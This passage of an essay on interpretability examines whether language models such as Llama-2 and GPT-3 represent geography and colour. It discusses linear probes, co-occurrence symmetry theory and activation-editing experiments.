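Llama-2 must therefore represent something about location beyond the country. This could be labels for states and provinces rather than a continuous map, because such labels would also put towns in a partly correct order. Country labels cannot explain Gurnee and Tegmark's maps of only the United States, since every place has the same one. But state labels could explain a good part of those maps, and some of the place names contain the state.

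### Why holding out continents gives a worse result

If the model has one layout for the whole world, a probe trained on four continents should have some success locating places on the fifth. Barenholtz held out each continent in turn, and the probes failed this test. Across all held-out predictions, R² for Llama-2 was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than always guessing the average position. The other models and the static vectors also had negative scores. The table gives Llama-2's median errors.

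| Continent held out | Latitude error | Longitude error |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 19.5° | 16.9° |
| Americas | 26.6° | 152.5° |
| Asia | 6.5° | 70.3° |
| Europe | 34.4° | 23.6° |
| Oceania | 54.4° | 147.8° |
| None (random split) | 3° | 8° |

This seems to contradict the test with held-out countries, in which the probe did much better than chance. One reason is that the scores measure different things. Proximity error depends on relative nearness, so a probe that puts every Polish town 1,000 kilometers too far south can still score well if few other predictions land nearer to Poland. R² depends on absolute position and squares the full 1,000-kilometer error for every town, so the same shift can produce a bad score.

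The gaps in the probes' training data also differ in size. A probe trained without Poland still has examples from Germany, Czechia and Lithuania, while one trained without the Americas has almost no examples from farther west than Iceland.

The huge longitude errors for the Americas would occur even if the model stored each place's exact position on a sphere. Suppose we fitted a linear probe for longitude to those positions, using places spread evenly along the equator from 20 degrees west to 180 degrees east. The best-fitting probe would put a place at 74 degrees west, the longitude of New York, at about 46 degrees east. This 120-degree error would occur because longitude is not a linear function of position on a sphere. A probe for each place's three-dimensional coordinates would avoid this problem, but Barenholtz did not report one.

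The latitude errors are harder to explain away, because Canada covers much of the same range of latitudes as Europe and the probe had trained on Canadian places. It still missed European latitudes by a median of 34 degrees. If the activations encoded latitude along the same direction on every continent, and the probe had found that direction, the error should have been much smaller. The probe may instead have relied on regional cues that work only on the continents it trained on. A shared direction could still exist in that case, but there is little positive evidence for one.

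### Does an origin in word associations rule out a map?

In *muddles about models*, Marcus draws a stronger conclusion than Barenholtz. He argues that language models have only "correlations in word space", and that Gurnee and Tegmark's results do not change this. As evidence, he cites a system that made up a fact about a journalist's career, an error he attributes to the system having no internal model of what the journalist had done.

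But showing that a map can come from word associations doesn't show that it isn't a map. Nearby places tend to appear in similar text, so a system that learned only from text could acquire a real layout of the world. In a comment on jacob_drori's post, the writer gwern observed that some people conclude large language models are nothing special because word2vec can do much the same, but that one could equally conclude that word2vec has learned a crude model of the world.

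Barenholtz argues that we cannot tell from a probe's accuracy, even on places held out at random, whether language models have such a model, and explicitly does not claim that they lack one. The results support this narrower claim well, since static vectors pass the same kind of test with a lower score.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the language models. Wikipedia2Vec starts from the correct article for each place, and the place data also come from Wikipedia, whereas Llama-2 has to identify each place from its name alone. Pythia's results suggest how much identification matters. Its R² is about the same as that of the static place vectors, but its median error is half as large, so it must make more very large errors. Confusing places with similar names would produce such errors.

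Llama-2 still does clearly better than the static place vectors. Its median error is less than a third of theirs, and it orders places within countries better. Averaging Llama-2's own input embeddings over the pieces of a name gives an R² of only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, so its lead does not come simply from combining those pieces. The rest of the network improves the predictions, though much of the improvement is a better guess at the country. Barenholtz tested no model larger than Llama-2 7B, so newer and larger models might do better within countries or on a held-out continent.

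Work on image models gives another reason to distinguish between decoding coordinates from a model and showing that it has a map. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) generated data from two hidden numbers and passed it through small networks. At a width of about 100, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly, even from an untrained network with random weights. A probe could not recover coordinates from place names passed through a random network, because a name doesn't determine a place's coordinates the way the simulated data determined the two numbers. But the experiment shows that a probe can succeed when the property it recovers has little to do with how the network arranges its vectors.

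Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also run the regression backward, predicting the network's vectors from the hidden numbers. At a width of 1,024, R² was 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights and about 0.2 for a random network. For Llama-2, the backward regression would measure how much of the variation among place vectors follows latitude and longitude. A high score would still not show that the model knows more than which country a place is in, because vectors that encoded only the country could also score well if they happened to be arranged geographically.

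Barenholtz suggests tests in which a place's location conflicts with the associations of its name. For example, an experimenter could describe an invented town in northern Finland with a Spanish name, then check whether the probe's prediction matches the description or the name.

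## Why do word statistics produce color wheels and maps?

Static word vectors, which come from word counts alone, contain a rough world map and order the colors about as well as much larger models do. Karkada and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Words for nearby months, years or places appear together more often than words for distant ones. If their rate of co-occurrence, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between them, the words' embeddings must form waves over the calendar, the timeline or the map. Plotting these waves against each other gives a circle for months, a curve for years and a sheet for places.

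### From word counts to coordinates

The theory starts from a table with one row and one column for every word in the vocabulary. Each cell compares how often two words occur near each other, P(i,j), with how often they would do so by chance, P(i)P(j):

M(i,j) = [P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)]

A value of 0 means that the words co-occur as often as chance predicts. If they co-occur r times as often, the value is 2(r − 1)/(r + 1). For r = 2, this gives 0.67, close to the PMI of 0.69. For the earlier example of "red" and "orange", where r = 8, it gives 1.56, compared with a PMI of 2.1. Unlike PMI, M stays between −2 and 2, so a few extreme pairs cannot dominate it.

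Training word2vec amounts to finding a vector for each word such that the inner products between vectors (multiply matching numbers, then add) reproduce this table as closely as possible. Karkada and other colleagues had shown in 2025 that the table's eigenvectors approximately determine these vectors. An eigenvector is a list of scores, one per word, that keeps its proportions when we replace each word's score with the sum of all the scores, weighted by the values in that word's row. Every score gets multiplied by the same number, called the eigenvalue.

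An embedding with d numbers per word uses the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. A word's coordinate on each axis is its score multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue. The researchers therefore computed their embeddings directly from the table, with no need to train a network.

### Six hues in a ring

Six hue words are enough to show how such a table produces a circle. In this invented example, M is 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for neighboring hues, 0.1 for hues two steps apart and 0 for opposite hues. Neighbors then co-occur 1.67 times as often as chance predicts, and opposites co-occur exactly at the chance rate.

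| | Red | Orange | Yellow | Green | Blue | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Orange | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Yellow | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Blue | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Purple | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Now give the hues the scores 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5, which rise and fall once around the ring. The new score for "red" is 1 + 0.25 − 0.05 + 0 − 0.05 + 0.25, or 1.4. The same sum for "orange" gives 0.7, which is 1.4 times its old score of 0.5. The other four also grow by a factor of 1.4, so this wave is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 1.4. Sliding the wave a quarter of the way around the ring gives a second eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The full list is:

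| Eigenvalue | Pattern of scores around the ring | Share of variance after centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | the same for every hue | none |
| 1.4 (twice) | one wave | 74% |
| 0.4 (twice) | two waves | 21% |
| 0.2 | alternating between plus and minus | 5% |

The first pattern gives all six hues the same coordinate, so subtracting the average vector, as principal component analysis does, removes it. The remaining eigenvalues add up to 3.8, and the two single waves account for 2.8 of that. These waves are a cosine and a sine, so together they place the hues in order on a circle of radius 0.68.

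Real color words have exceptions, such as "red" and "green", which appear together in text about Christmas. Suppose we raise the value for that pair from 0 to 0.5, the same as for "red" and "orange". The two leading components still show the six hues in the right order and hold 69 percent of the variance, although "red" and "green" move inward, to 0.50 from the center. A plot of the leading components can therefore show a tidy color wheel even when the full set of similarities, which RSA uses, fits human color space less well. This may partly explain why color words look orderly in plots while their correlations with CIELAB are only about 0.2.

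### Why distance alone gives waves

Karkada and colleagues' central assumption is translation symmetry, which means that moving both words of a pair by the same amount along the continuum leaves their value in the table unchanged. For example, "January" and "March" should co-occur as strongly as "June" and "August". When the words are evenly spaced on a ring, each row of the table is then the row above it shifted by one place, as with the six hues. The eigenvectors of such a table are waves, whatever numbers the first row contains. The numbers affect only the eigenvalues, and if co-occurrence falls off steadily with distance, the slowest waves normally have the largest eigenvalues.

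For months and years, the researchers found that the fall-off is close to exponential, exp(−distance/σ), where a larger σ means a slower decline. If the distance around the ring is 2, the eigenvalue of the nth pair of waves is then proportional to 1/(1 + π²σ²n²). With many evenly spaced words, the first pair, which forms the circle, therefore holds at most about 61 percent of the variance, and the faster waves hold the rest. The second pair completes two cycles per circuit, so in three dimensions the loop of months rises and falls twice, like the rim of a saddle-shaped potato chip.

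Years do not wrap around, so their waves fit between two ends. The first component is low for early years and high for late ones. The second has one sign at both ends and the opposite sign in the middle. Plotting these two components against each other gives a horseshoe, and the faster waves add ripples to it.

On a regular grid of places, the waves run across a surface. The slowest ones change gradually across the map, some from west to east and others from north to south, so the leading components form a smooth sheet. US states do not lie on a grid, so the researchers had to compute the eigenvectors for the states numerically.

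### How a linear probe reads off the position

A wave is not a coordinate, but a weighted sum of waves can come close to one. For positions x between −1 and 1, the sum is

x ≈ (2/π) [sin(πx) − ½ sin(2πx) + ⅓ sin(3πx) − …]

For a word at 0.5, one wave gives an estimate of 0.64, three give 0.42 and five give 0.55. A linear probe only needs to learn these weights, so it can recover latitude even when no single component of the vectors is latitude.

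Karkada and colleagues also prove a limit on the error. Suppose a probe uses the r leading components of words on a grid with D dimensions. Let V be 2 for a line and π for a flat map. With many words, the share of the variation that the best probe leaves unexplained is at most

(6/π²) / [(r/V)^(1/D) − √D/2]

Expressed as R², the bound guarantees the following scores:

| Components used | R² on a line, at least | R² on a map, at least |
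|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

Maps need more components because waves can cross a surface in many more ways than they can run along a line. But the guarantee assumes an evenly spaced grid that wraps around at the edges, and it applies to the words used to fit the probe, not to held-out words.

The researchers tested the predicted decline on Wikipedia embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020. In each of 100 trials, they fitted a probe on 60 randomly chosen years and tested it on the rest. The training error fell at about the predicted rate as the number of components grew. At 60 components, the probe could fit its training years exactly, but its error on the other years rose sharply. Penalizing large weights removed this increase.

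The theory also explains why Gurnee and Tegmark found that rank correlation rose quickly in Llama-2 while R² rose slowly. Slow waves put places in roughly the right order, but exact positions require faster waves. Labels for large regions could instead explain this result.

### Do real texts have this symmetry?

Karkada and colleagues checked their assumption on English Wikipedia, using 2.7 billion words and the 25,000 most frequent words. They counted two words as co-occurring if they were at most 16 words apart, and gave closer pairs more weight. For months, the values depended mainly on the interval between the two months and fit the exponential curve well, except for the value of a month with itself. This exception matters little, because adding the same amount to every cell on the table's diagonal raises all the eigenvalues equally and doesn't change the eigenvectors.

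The curve estimated from the counts predicted the shape of the embeddings. The months formed the predicted circle, except for "May", which is also a verb and was excluded when computing the components. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, "May" was out of place at every layer when the prompt was only the name of the month. When the prompt began "The month of the year is", the distortion faded over successive layers as the model processed the context.

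The years from 1700 to 2020 also followed the predicted curves, with kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. In Gemma, years with the same last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had similar activations because the model reads each digit separately. Such effects of notation can coexist with the predicted shape.

The evidence on maps is weaker. For the 48 contiguous US states, the researchers computed what the leading patterns would be if co-occurrence depended only on the distance between the states' centers. They compared these patterns with those in Wikipedia embeddings, the text embedding model EmbeddingGemma, and Gemma 2 2B. The patterns look alike, but the researchers judged the match and chose their formula's two parameters by eye. For Gemma, they left out the first component, which mostly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from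 the rest.

They did not test cities around the world, so the theory leaves open whether Llama-2's world map contains much location information beyond the country. If co-occurrence drops sharply at national borders, it does not depend only on distance, and the leading eigenvectors could be blocks of countries instead of smooth waves.

The simplest version of the theory also assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, but the Wikipedia table has about as many negative as positive ones. The researchers give a weaker assumption that allows both. Their fitted curves predict the relative sizes and frequencies of the waves well, but usually get the overall size wrong.

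### Removing every link between months

The months form a circle even without the statistics from sentences that mention two of them. Karkada and colleagues set all the month-month values in the Wikipedia table to zero, as if months co-occurred exactly as often as chance predicts, and then computed embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word. The months still formed a circle in the right order (again leaving out "May"), and the inner products between their vectors came close to the deleted month-month values.

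They describe the experiment as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they changed only the table, which is a milder intervention. Deleting a sentence about skiing in December and January would also remove evidence that links "ski" with each month, while the altered table keeps that evidence.

This kind of evidence restores the circle. "Ski" appears with "December" more than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Embeddings with 25,000 numbers per word could reproduce the altered table exactly, including its zeros, but those with only 1,000 have to rely on patterns that many words share, such as the season.

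A smaller experiment supports this explanation. Ten highly seasonal words were enough to put the 12 months in order, even with all the month-month values set to zero. The words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not recover this order. The reconstruction also improved as the researchers added words, and faster with the most seasonal words than with random ones.

Their model of this effect treats the time of year, t, as a latent. Each word i has a season t(i) in which it is most common, and its probability at time t is

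P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − t(i))]

where g is highest at zero and averages to zero over the year. For example, let g be a cosine with a height of 0.8. If "ski" peaks in January, it is then 1.8 times as common as usual in January and 0.2 times as common in July.

The model also assumes that words are independent once the time of year is known. To find how often two words co-occur, we multiply their probabilities at each time and average over the year. "Ski" and another word that peaks in January co-occur 1.32 times as often as they would by chance. The ratio is 1 for a word that peaks three months later and 0.68 for one that peaks in July. Because the ratio depends only on how far apart the two peaks are, we can derive translation symmetry from the model instead of assuming it.

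The model also shows why the circle is robust. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. With 1,000 such words in the example above, the eigenvalue of the slowest wave is about 160. The largest eigenvalue of the 12-by-12 block of months is about 2, so deleting that block can change the wave's eigenvalue by only about 1 percent. If the months were the only seasonal words, deleting the block would remove the wave. The experiment thus shows redundancy among words within a text, which is different from redundancy between text and perception.

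*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues, 2025) had explained a similar result for yes-or-no attributes such as sex and royalty. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", even when the corpus contains none of the word pairs in the analogy. In the later theory, which combines the two kinds of attribute, seasonal waves and analogies occupy separate directions, so a vocabulary with many other patterns can still contain a circle of months.

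### When the circle disappears, and another way to get a map

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues independently found the calendar pattern. They recorded which of 10,000 words occurred in each of a set of Wikipedia passages. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on these records. The months formed a circle both in the raw data and in the network's weights, and "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months they occur with.

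When Prieto and colleagues gave the network more dimensions, the circle of months disappeared because each month could have its own direction. Roman numerals kept their order up to a larger network size. The embeddings in the symmetry theory are different because their inner products have to reproduce the co-occurrence table even when there are plenty of dimensions. An autoencoder only has to reproduce its input, and it uses the correlations between words to do so with fewer dimensions. Whether a model shows a circle can therefore depend on its task and size as well as its text.

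They also trained a small network to tell in which direction one US city lies from another, for instance that Seattle is northwest of Denver. No pair appeared more than once, so the network had no co-occurrence patterns to learn from. A linear probe could still recover the coordinates of cities left out of the probe's training, with an R² of 0.98. The network had learned coordinates because subtracting one city's coordinates from another's gives the direction. Text also contains many statements about directions and distances, so a large language model could learn part of its map this way. The fit with co-occurrence does not rule that out.

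### Why the curves bend

Modell and colleagues explain the same shapes by starting from the concept instead of the corpus. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair, such as hues with their distances around the color wheel. Their first hypothesis is that each value has its own direction in the model and that the direction changes continuously with the value. If so, the model's representation must have the same basic form as the concept, so a ring of hues becomes a closed loop, though it may be bent and stretched.

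Their second hypothesis is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of two vectors decreases smoothly with the squared distance between the values. If the vectors have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For example, if the similarity of two nearby years is 1 − 0.02 × (difference in years)², the vectors for consecutive years are 0.2 apart. Length along the curve is therefore proportional to the difference between the values. A century has a length of about 20, but two vectors of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart, so the curve has to wind through many dimensions.

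Modell and colleagues suggest that this bending is useful. The next layer can read the value off a simple arc with a weighted sum. If the curve winds through more dimensions, the layer can also compute other functions of the value, such as its square. This could explain why a model keeps the faster waves, while Karkada and colleagues' theory explains where the waves come from.

The two theories are not fully consistent. The second hypothesis requires similarity to depend smoothly on the squared distance, but if similarity falls off exponentially with distance, it has a sharp peak at zero. The curve would then grow infinitely long as the words became more closely spaced. Keeping only the slow waves removes the problem. This may be one reason Modell and colleagues had to reduce their text embeddings to a few components before distances along the curve matched distances in the concept, although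 they suspect that the discarded components contain further aspects of meaning.

They also found that the years of the 20th century are not evenly spaced in GPT-2. Distances along the curve matched differences in the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, with a correlation of 0.99, but plain differences in years fitted poorly. On this logarithmic scale, 1990 and 1999 are almost five times as far apart as 1900 and 1909. Translation symmetry can hold on such a scale, but then it does not hold in plain years, whereas on Wikipedia it roughly does. The theory does not predict which scale a given corpus will follow.

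Points can also lie on a smooth curve without the model using the space between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined the ring of weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B using more than 30,000 excerpts from web text. The activations clustered around the seven days, with empty stretches between them. Adding a time of day moved an activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. This is compatible with the symmetry theory, which predicts only where the words lie. Color words leave smaller gaps, since words such as "teal" fall between "green" and "blue", but they are still a finite set of points.

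### Does the explanation extend to color?

Karkada and colleagues list hues among the cyclic concepts their theory should cover, but their experiments are all about time and place. In their discussion, they extend the theory to color only by assuming that pairwise word statistics also produce the color wheel. They loosely call the wheel "a form of perceptual grounding".

Some earlier results fit the conjecture. Abdou and colleagues found that fastText, which compresses co-occurrence into a few hundred numbers per word, matched CIELAB better than raw PMI lists did. We would expect this under the theory, because compression keeps the patterns that many words share and drops much of the noise. But fastText also differs from the lists in other ways, which might explain the better match. Loyola and colleagues also attribute the match in the early layers to co-occurrence, giving examples such as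 "sky blue" and "blood red", but they did not measure it.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that colors in Llama 3.1 8B lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as a second dimension. A two-dimensional version of the theory could produce such a surface. But one of their color tasks used hex codes, so the shape may come partly from the numbers in those codes.

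No published work seems to have tested color words for translation symmetry. A simple test would count how often each pair of hue words co-occurs, correct for chance, and check whether pairs equally far apart on the color wheel have similar values. The fit would probably be worse than for months. Months are evenly spaced and belong to one calendar, whereas hue words cover unequal stretches of the wheel, and many have other meanings or occur together for reasons unrelated to hue. The six-hue example suggests that the order could survive a few such exceptions, but it does not show that the order would survive many.

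Even a good fit would not explain why the distance between hues affects how people write. Writers mention neighboring months together because events and plans run from one to the next. The reason is less obvious for colors, though "orange" and "red" may appear together because both describe the same scenes, such as sunsets and autumn leaves. A wheel in the embeddings also doesn't show that the statistics come from perception. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to the tree of categories in WordNet, a dictionary database that links words such as "dog" and "animal". There, too, words that are closer in the tree co-occur more often, and the embeddings reflect the tree.

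The closest counterpart to the month experiment is *Learning about color from language*, which altered the training text of word embeddings to find out which sentences produce the associations people make between colors and adjectives. The embeddings learned these associations mainly from indirect co-occurrence, in which a color word and an adjective each appear with the same third word. "Ski" and "beach" link the months in the same way. The study did not examine how colors relate to each other. To test the color wheel, one could set every co-occurrence value between two color words to zero and see whether words such as "sunset", "leaf" and "sky" still put the hues in order.

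## Can models use spatial and color structure, or do they only contain it?

A successful probe shows that a property can be computed from a model's activations, not that the model uses it. Suppose a model represents each city with three numbers. The first is 1 for cities in Spain, the second is 1 for cities in Poland, and the third is the latitude. If the next layer uses only the first two numbers to name the country, a probe can still recover latitude perfectly, but latitude never affects the answer. Changing Seville's third number from 37 to 54 leaves the answer at "Spain", while swapping its first two numbers changes the answer to "Poland".

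Real models could easily contain unused structure of this kind. If Karkada and colleagues are right, fitting word statistics produces the waves that make up a map, whether or not later layers use the map. Gurnee and Tegmark also acknowledge that the model may use only simpler features, such as country labels, which the probe combines into a map. To test whether a model uses a map, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes as the map predicts.

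### Neurons for place and time

Gurnee and Tegmark searched Llama-2 for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as their probes. They found some that responded to location across all the types of place in their data, and others that responded to dates. They then altered four of these neurons in the 7B model.

One neuron's activity had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The researchers fixed the neuron's activity at a range of values while the model completed sentences ending in "was written in 19", where the next digit gives the decade. They tried a famous song, a film and a book, and changing the neuron's activity could change the predicted decade for all three.

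They set one space neuron at a time to zero, rather than moving it through a range of values, while the model processed Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they then listed the ten contexts in which next-token prediction worsened most. For one neuron, all ten contexts concerned climate or temperature. In the worst case, the probability of "Aw", the code for a tropical savanna climate, fell to about an eighth of its original value. For the other neuron, the word to be predicted was "Europe" in half of the contexts, including a sentence about Mount Etna being one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe.

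Gurnee and Tegmark call the existence of such neurons very strong evidence that the model uses spatial and temporal features. This seems fair for the time neuron, at least for the three works they tried. The evidence for space is weaker, because removing a neuron that only labels places as European would have the same effect as removing one that tracks longitude. We also can't judge from a list of the ten worst contexts how much the neuron matters in ordinary text.

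### Moving a city inside the model

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained probes to locate cities from the activations of GPT-Neo, a text-only model with 1.3 billion parameters. They used the probes to calculate how to change a city's activation so that the probes would place the city closer to, or farther from, its true position. They made this change halfway through the network and had the model complete a sentence saying which country the city was in.

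Moving cities toward their true positions raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving them away reduced it to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already performing close to its best, so better coordinates could not help much, but worse ones removed information it needed.

The two edits may also have differed greatly in size. With a linear probe and squared error, each step is proportional to the current error, so steps shrink as they approach the true location and grow as they move away from it. If each step changed the error by 5 percent, the 80 steps used in the experiment would reduce an error of 10 degrees to less than 0.2 degrees when moving toward the truth and increase it to about 500 degrees when moving away. Those coordinates would be outside the range found on Earth, and an activation that far from its normal range could disrupt the model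 for reasons unrelated to geography. Random noise did no harm in a related test, but that rules out this explanation only if the noise was as large as the edits.

A better test is to shift the model's representation of a city toward another real place and see whether the answer changes to match. Chen and colleagues shifted Tokyo toward Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not by enough to change the answer. The answer came from a classifier that the researchers had trained on the last layer, not from the model's next-word prediction.

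*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophical paper, makes two further objections. First, GPT-Neo learned only to predict text, so its success should not be judged by whether its answers about geography are true. Second, Chen and colleagues altered only the match with the real map, so they cannot tell whether altering a match with some other structure, such as the layout of country associations in text, would have had the same effect.

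### Does the edit change a place or just a number?

Edits can also change the coordinates a model states. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, looked for directions in Llama-2 that best predict the model's answers about birth years, populations, longitudes and other quantities. They then shifted the activations of 100 new people or places along each direction in small steps and asked for the quantity again. Shifts along one direction changed the philosopher Karl Popper's stated birth year from 1902 to 1929, 1964 and finally 2012, and shifts the other way lowered it to 1880.

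For Llama-2 13B, the rank correlation between the size of the shift and the stated number was 0.84 for birth year but 0.55 for longitude, which is harder because it jumps at 180 degrees.

The edits had large side effects. Shifting a person's birth year also shifted the stated year of death, with a correlation of 0.68, which is reasonable because people born later usually die later. But in the 7B model, the edits had an average effect of 0.65 on the intended property and 0.53 on other properties. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the 7B model partly uses a general scale from small to large numbers, and that the 13B model, where the gap was wider, has more specific directions.

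A shift along a general number scale would be enough to raise the longitude a model states, without moving the place on any internal map. The model may not use a map for such answers at all. The very precise star coordinates that models give also suggest this.

De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) ran a preliminary test of nearness on Gemma 2 2B in *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*. They gave the model sentences that placed each of 249 British towns a stated distance from "the city of" and left the city's name for the model to fill in. They then replaced some of the activations with those from a sentence that said "near" instead of giving a distance. The replacement had its strongest effect at the end of the stated quantity, such as "hundred" in "two hundred miles", and a weaker, more diffuse effect at "miles from". This shows that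 the number affects which city the model predicts, but not that the model compares the number with a distance on a map.

The clearest result from editing a model's activations concerns which state a city is in. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, asked a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, which accepts images as well as text, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model gave "Austin" a probability of 92 percent. When they swapped the directions for "Texas" and "California" in the activation at "Dallas", it gave "Sacramento" a probability of 89 percent. The model therefore uses the fact that Dallas is in Texas, but it could do so without representing how far Texas is from California.

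A model can also use a map even if its vectors aren't arranged like one. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) studies a network trained on random routes through Manhattan instead of ordinary text. The researchers inserted the vector for an intersection, gave the network a legal move, and checked which intersection's vector grew most. Repeating this recovered the street map, so the network uses the vectors to work out where a move leads. But the vectors cluster by which moves are legal at an intersection, so RSA with street distances could give a low score even though the network uses the map well.

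### Teaching GPT-3 a rotated compass

*Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) relied only on models' answers to test whether they can use spatial and color structure. Patel and Pavlick gave text-only models examples that link words to positions or colors written as text, then asked for words that the examples had left out. If a model has learned from text how "north", "south", "east" and "west" are related, a few examples should be enough for it to work out the rest.

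For positions, they used grids of zeros with a single 1. A 1 in the top row might be labeled "north" or "up", and a 1 in the top right corner "northeast". For colors, they used 367 names with their RGB values. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, using about 20 examples per prompt for grids and 60 for colors.

The rotated control prevents a model from succeeding by remembering the standard pairs from the web. If the compass turns by 90 degrees, the examples label the right edge of the grid "north" and the bottom edge "east", so the left edge must be "south" and the top edge "west". These labels contradict anything the model has read but keep all the relations among the words. For colors, the researchers rotated the whole set of RGB points. In the scrambled control, they assigned the words to points at random, which destroys the relations too. A model that relies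 on memory should do well only in the standard world, while one that relies on relations should do equally well in the standard and rotated worlds and badly in the scrambled one.

In the main test, the held-out words came from a different region of the domain from the examples. For instance, the examples might cover north, east and northeast, and the questions south, west and southwest. The table shows the percentage of correct first answers in the standard, rotated and scrambled worlds, in that order.

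| Model | Spatial words | Compass directions | Colors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 10 / 11 / 4 | 11 / 10 / 5 | 8 / 9 / 3 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 10 / 10 / 4 | 10 / 11 / 6 | 6 / 7 / 4 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 9 / 11 / 3 | 13 / 12 / 8 | 11 / 9 / 1 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 14 / 14 / 12 | 13 / 14 / 10 | 10 / 9 / 6 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 28 / 27 / 13 | 30 / 29 / 8 | 23 / 21 / 11 |
| Guessing a word from the domain | 16 | 13 | under 1 |

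GPT-3 showed the pattern expected from a model that uses relations. Rotating the grid had almost no effect on its score, while scrambling the grid reduced the score by at least half. When an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's three most probable ones, GPT-3 scored 60 percent on compass directions in the standard world, 61 in the rotated world and 9 in the scrambled one. The GPT-2 models scored at or below chance on both kinds of grid. They also failed an easier task in which the examples included every word and only the grid was new. No GPT-2 model scored above 13 percent on that task, while GPT-3 scored 45 percent on spatial words and 43 on compass directions.

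The color result is less convincing than the compass result because of how answers were scored. An answer counted as correct if it was part of the full name, so "blue" was correct for "navy blue". Every color prompt also included the six primary and secondary colors among its examples. A model could therefore compare the numbers, name the nearest basic color, and often be right without having learned anything about color from text. This strategy would work just as well after a rotation and fail after scrambling, so the controls can't detect it.

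Requiring the exact name makes this shortcut useless for names such as "navy blue". GPT-3 then scored 19 percent in the standard color world, 20 in the rotated one and 8 in the scrambled one, so the pattern holds. Its errors were also fairly close, with an average distance of 96 on the RGB scale between the color it named and the right one, compared with 175 for a random color name. *Representation in large language models* adds, in the model's favor, that "wine" counts as wrong when the answer is "dark red".

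Even so, a model could produce "dark blue" by combining "blue" with what the examples show about "dark red". This is harder to do in the compass test. A grid of zeros doesn't show that "south" is the opposite of "north", so the model must have learned that relation in training.

Patel and Pavlick also report over 40 percent accuracy for colors, but on an easier version of the test. They held out colors at random, so most were similar to colors in the examples. In a harder version, GPT-3 saw only the four main compass points and then named the directions between them, such as "northeast," correctly 12 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

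GPT-3 is over a hundred times as large as the largest GPT-2, so the study does not show at what size the ability appears. The study also does not link the ability to anything inside the model. GPT-3's answers might come from the geometry of its color and direction vectors, or from sentences in its training data about which directions are opposite.

### Where is the cup?

Models learn the relations in those tests during training, but they have to build the layout of a newly described scene from the prompt. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model descriptions such as "The cup is above the table." Linear probes recovered the relations almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because the prompt states them in words.

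The researchers added the average vectors for "above" and "right" and compared the sum with the vector for "diagonally above and right", then did the same for the other three diagonals. The angle between the sum and the diagonal vector averaged 67 degrees in the full activations but only 6 degrees in the few principal components that best separate the relations. A small part of the activations is therefore arranged like a plane with two axes, while most of each vector reflects something else.

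They then added a direction to the activation just before the model answered where an object was. The share of answers that matched the added direction varied widely:

| Direction added | Matching answers, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

Tehenan and colleagues conclude that the model uses this spatial representation when it generates text. But a vector that only made the word "above" more likely would also produce 100 matching answers. To rule this out, one could move the cup from above the table to below it, then ask where the cup is relative to a lamp that the prompt never compares it with. If the model represents a layout, the cup's inferred position relative to the lamp should change too.

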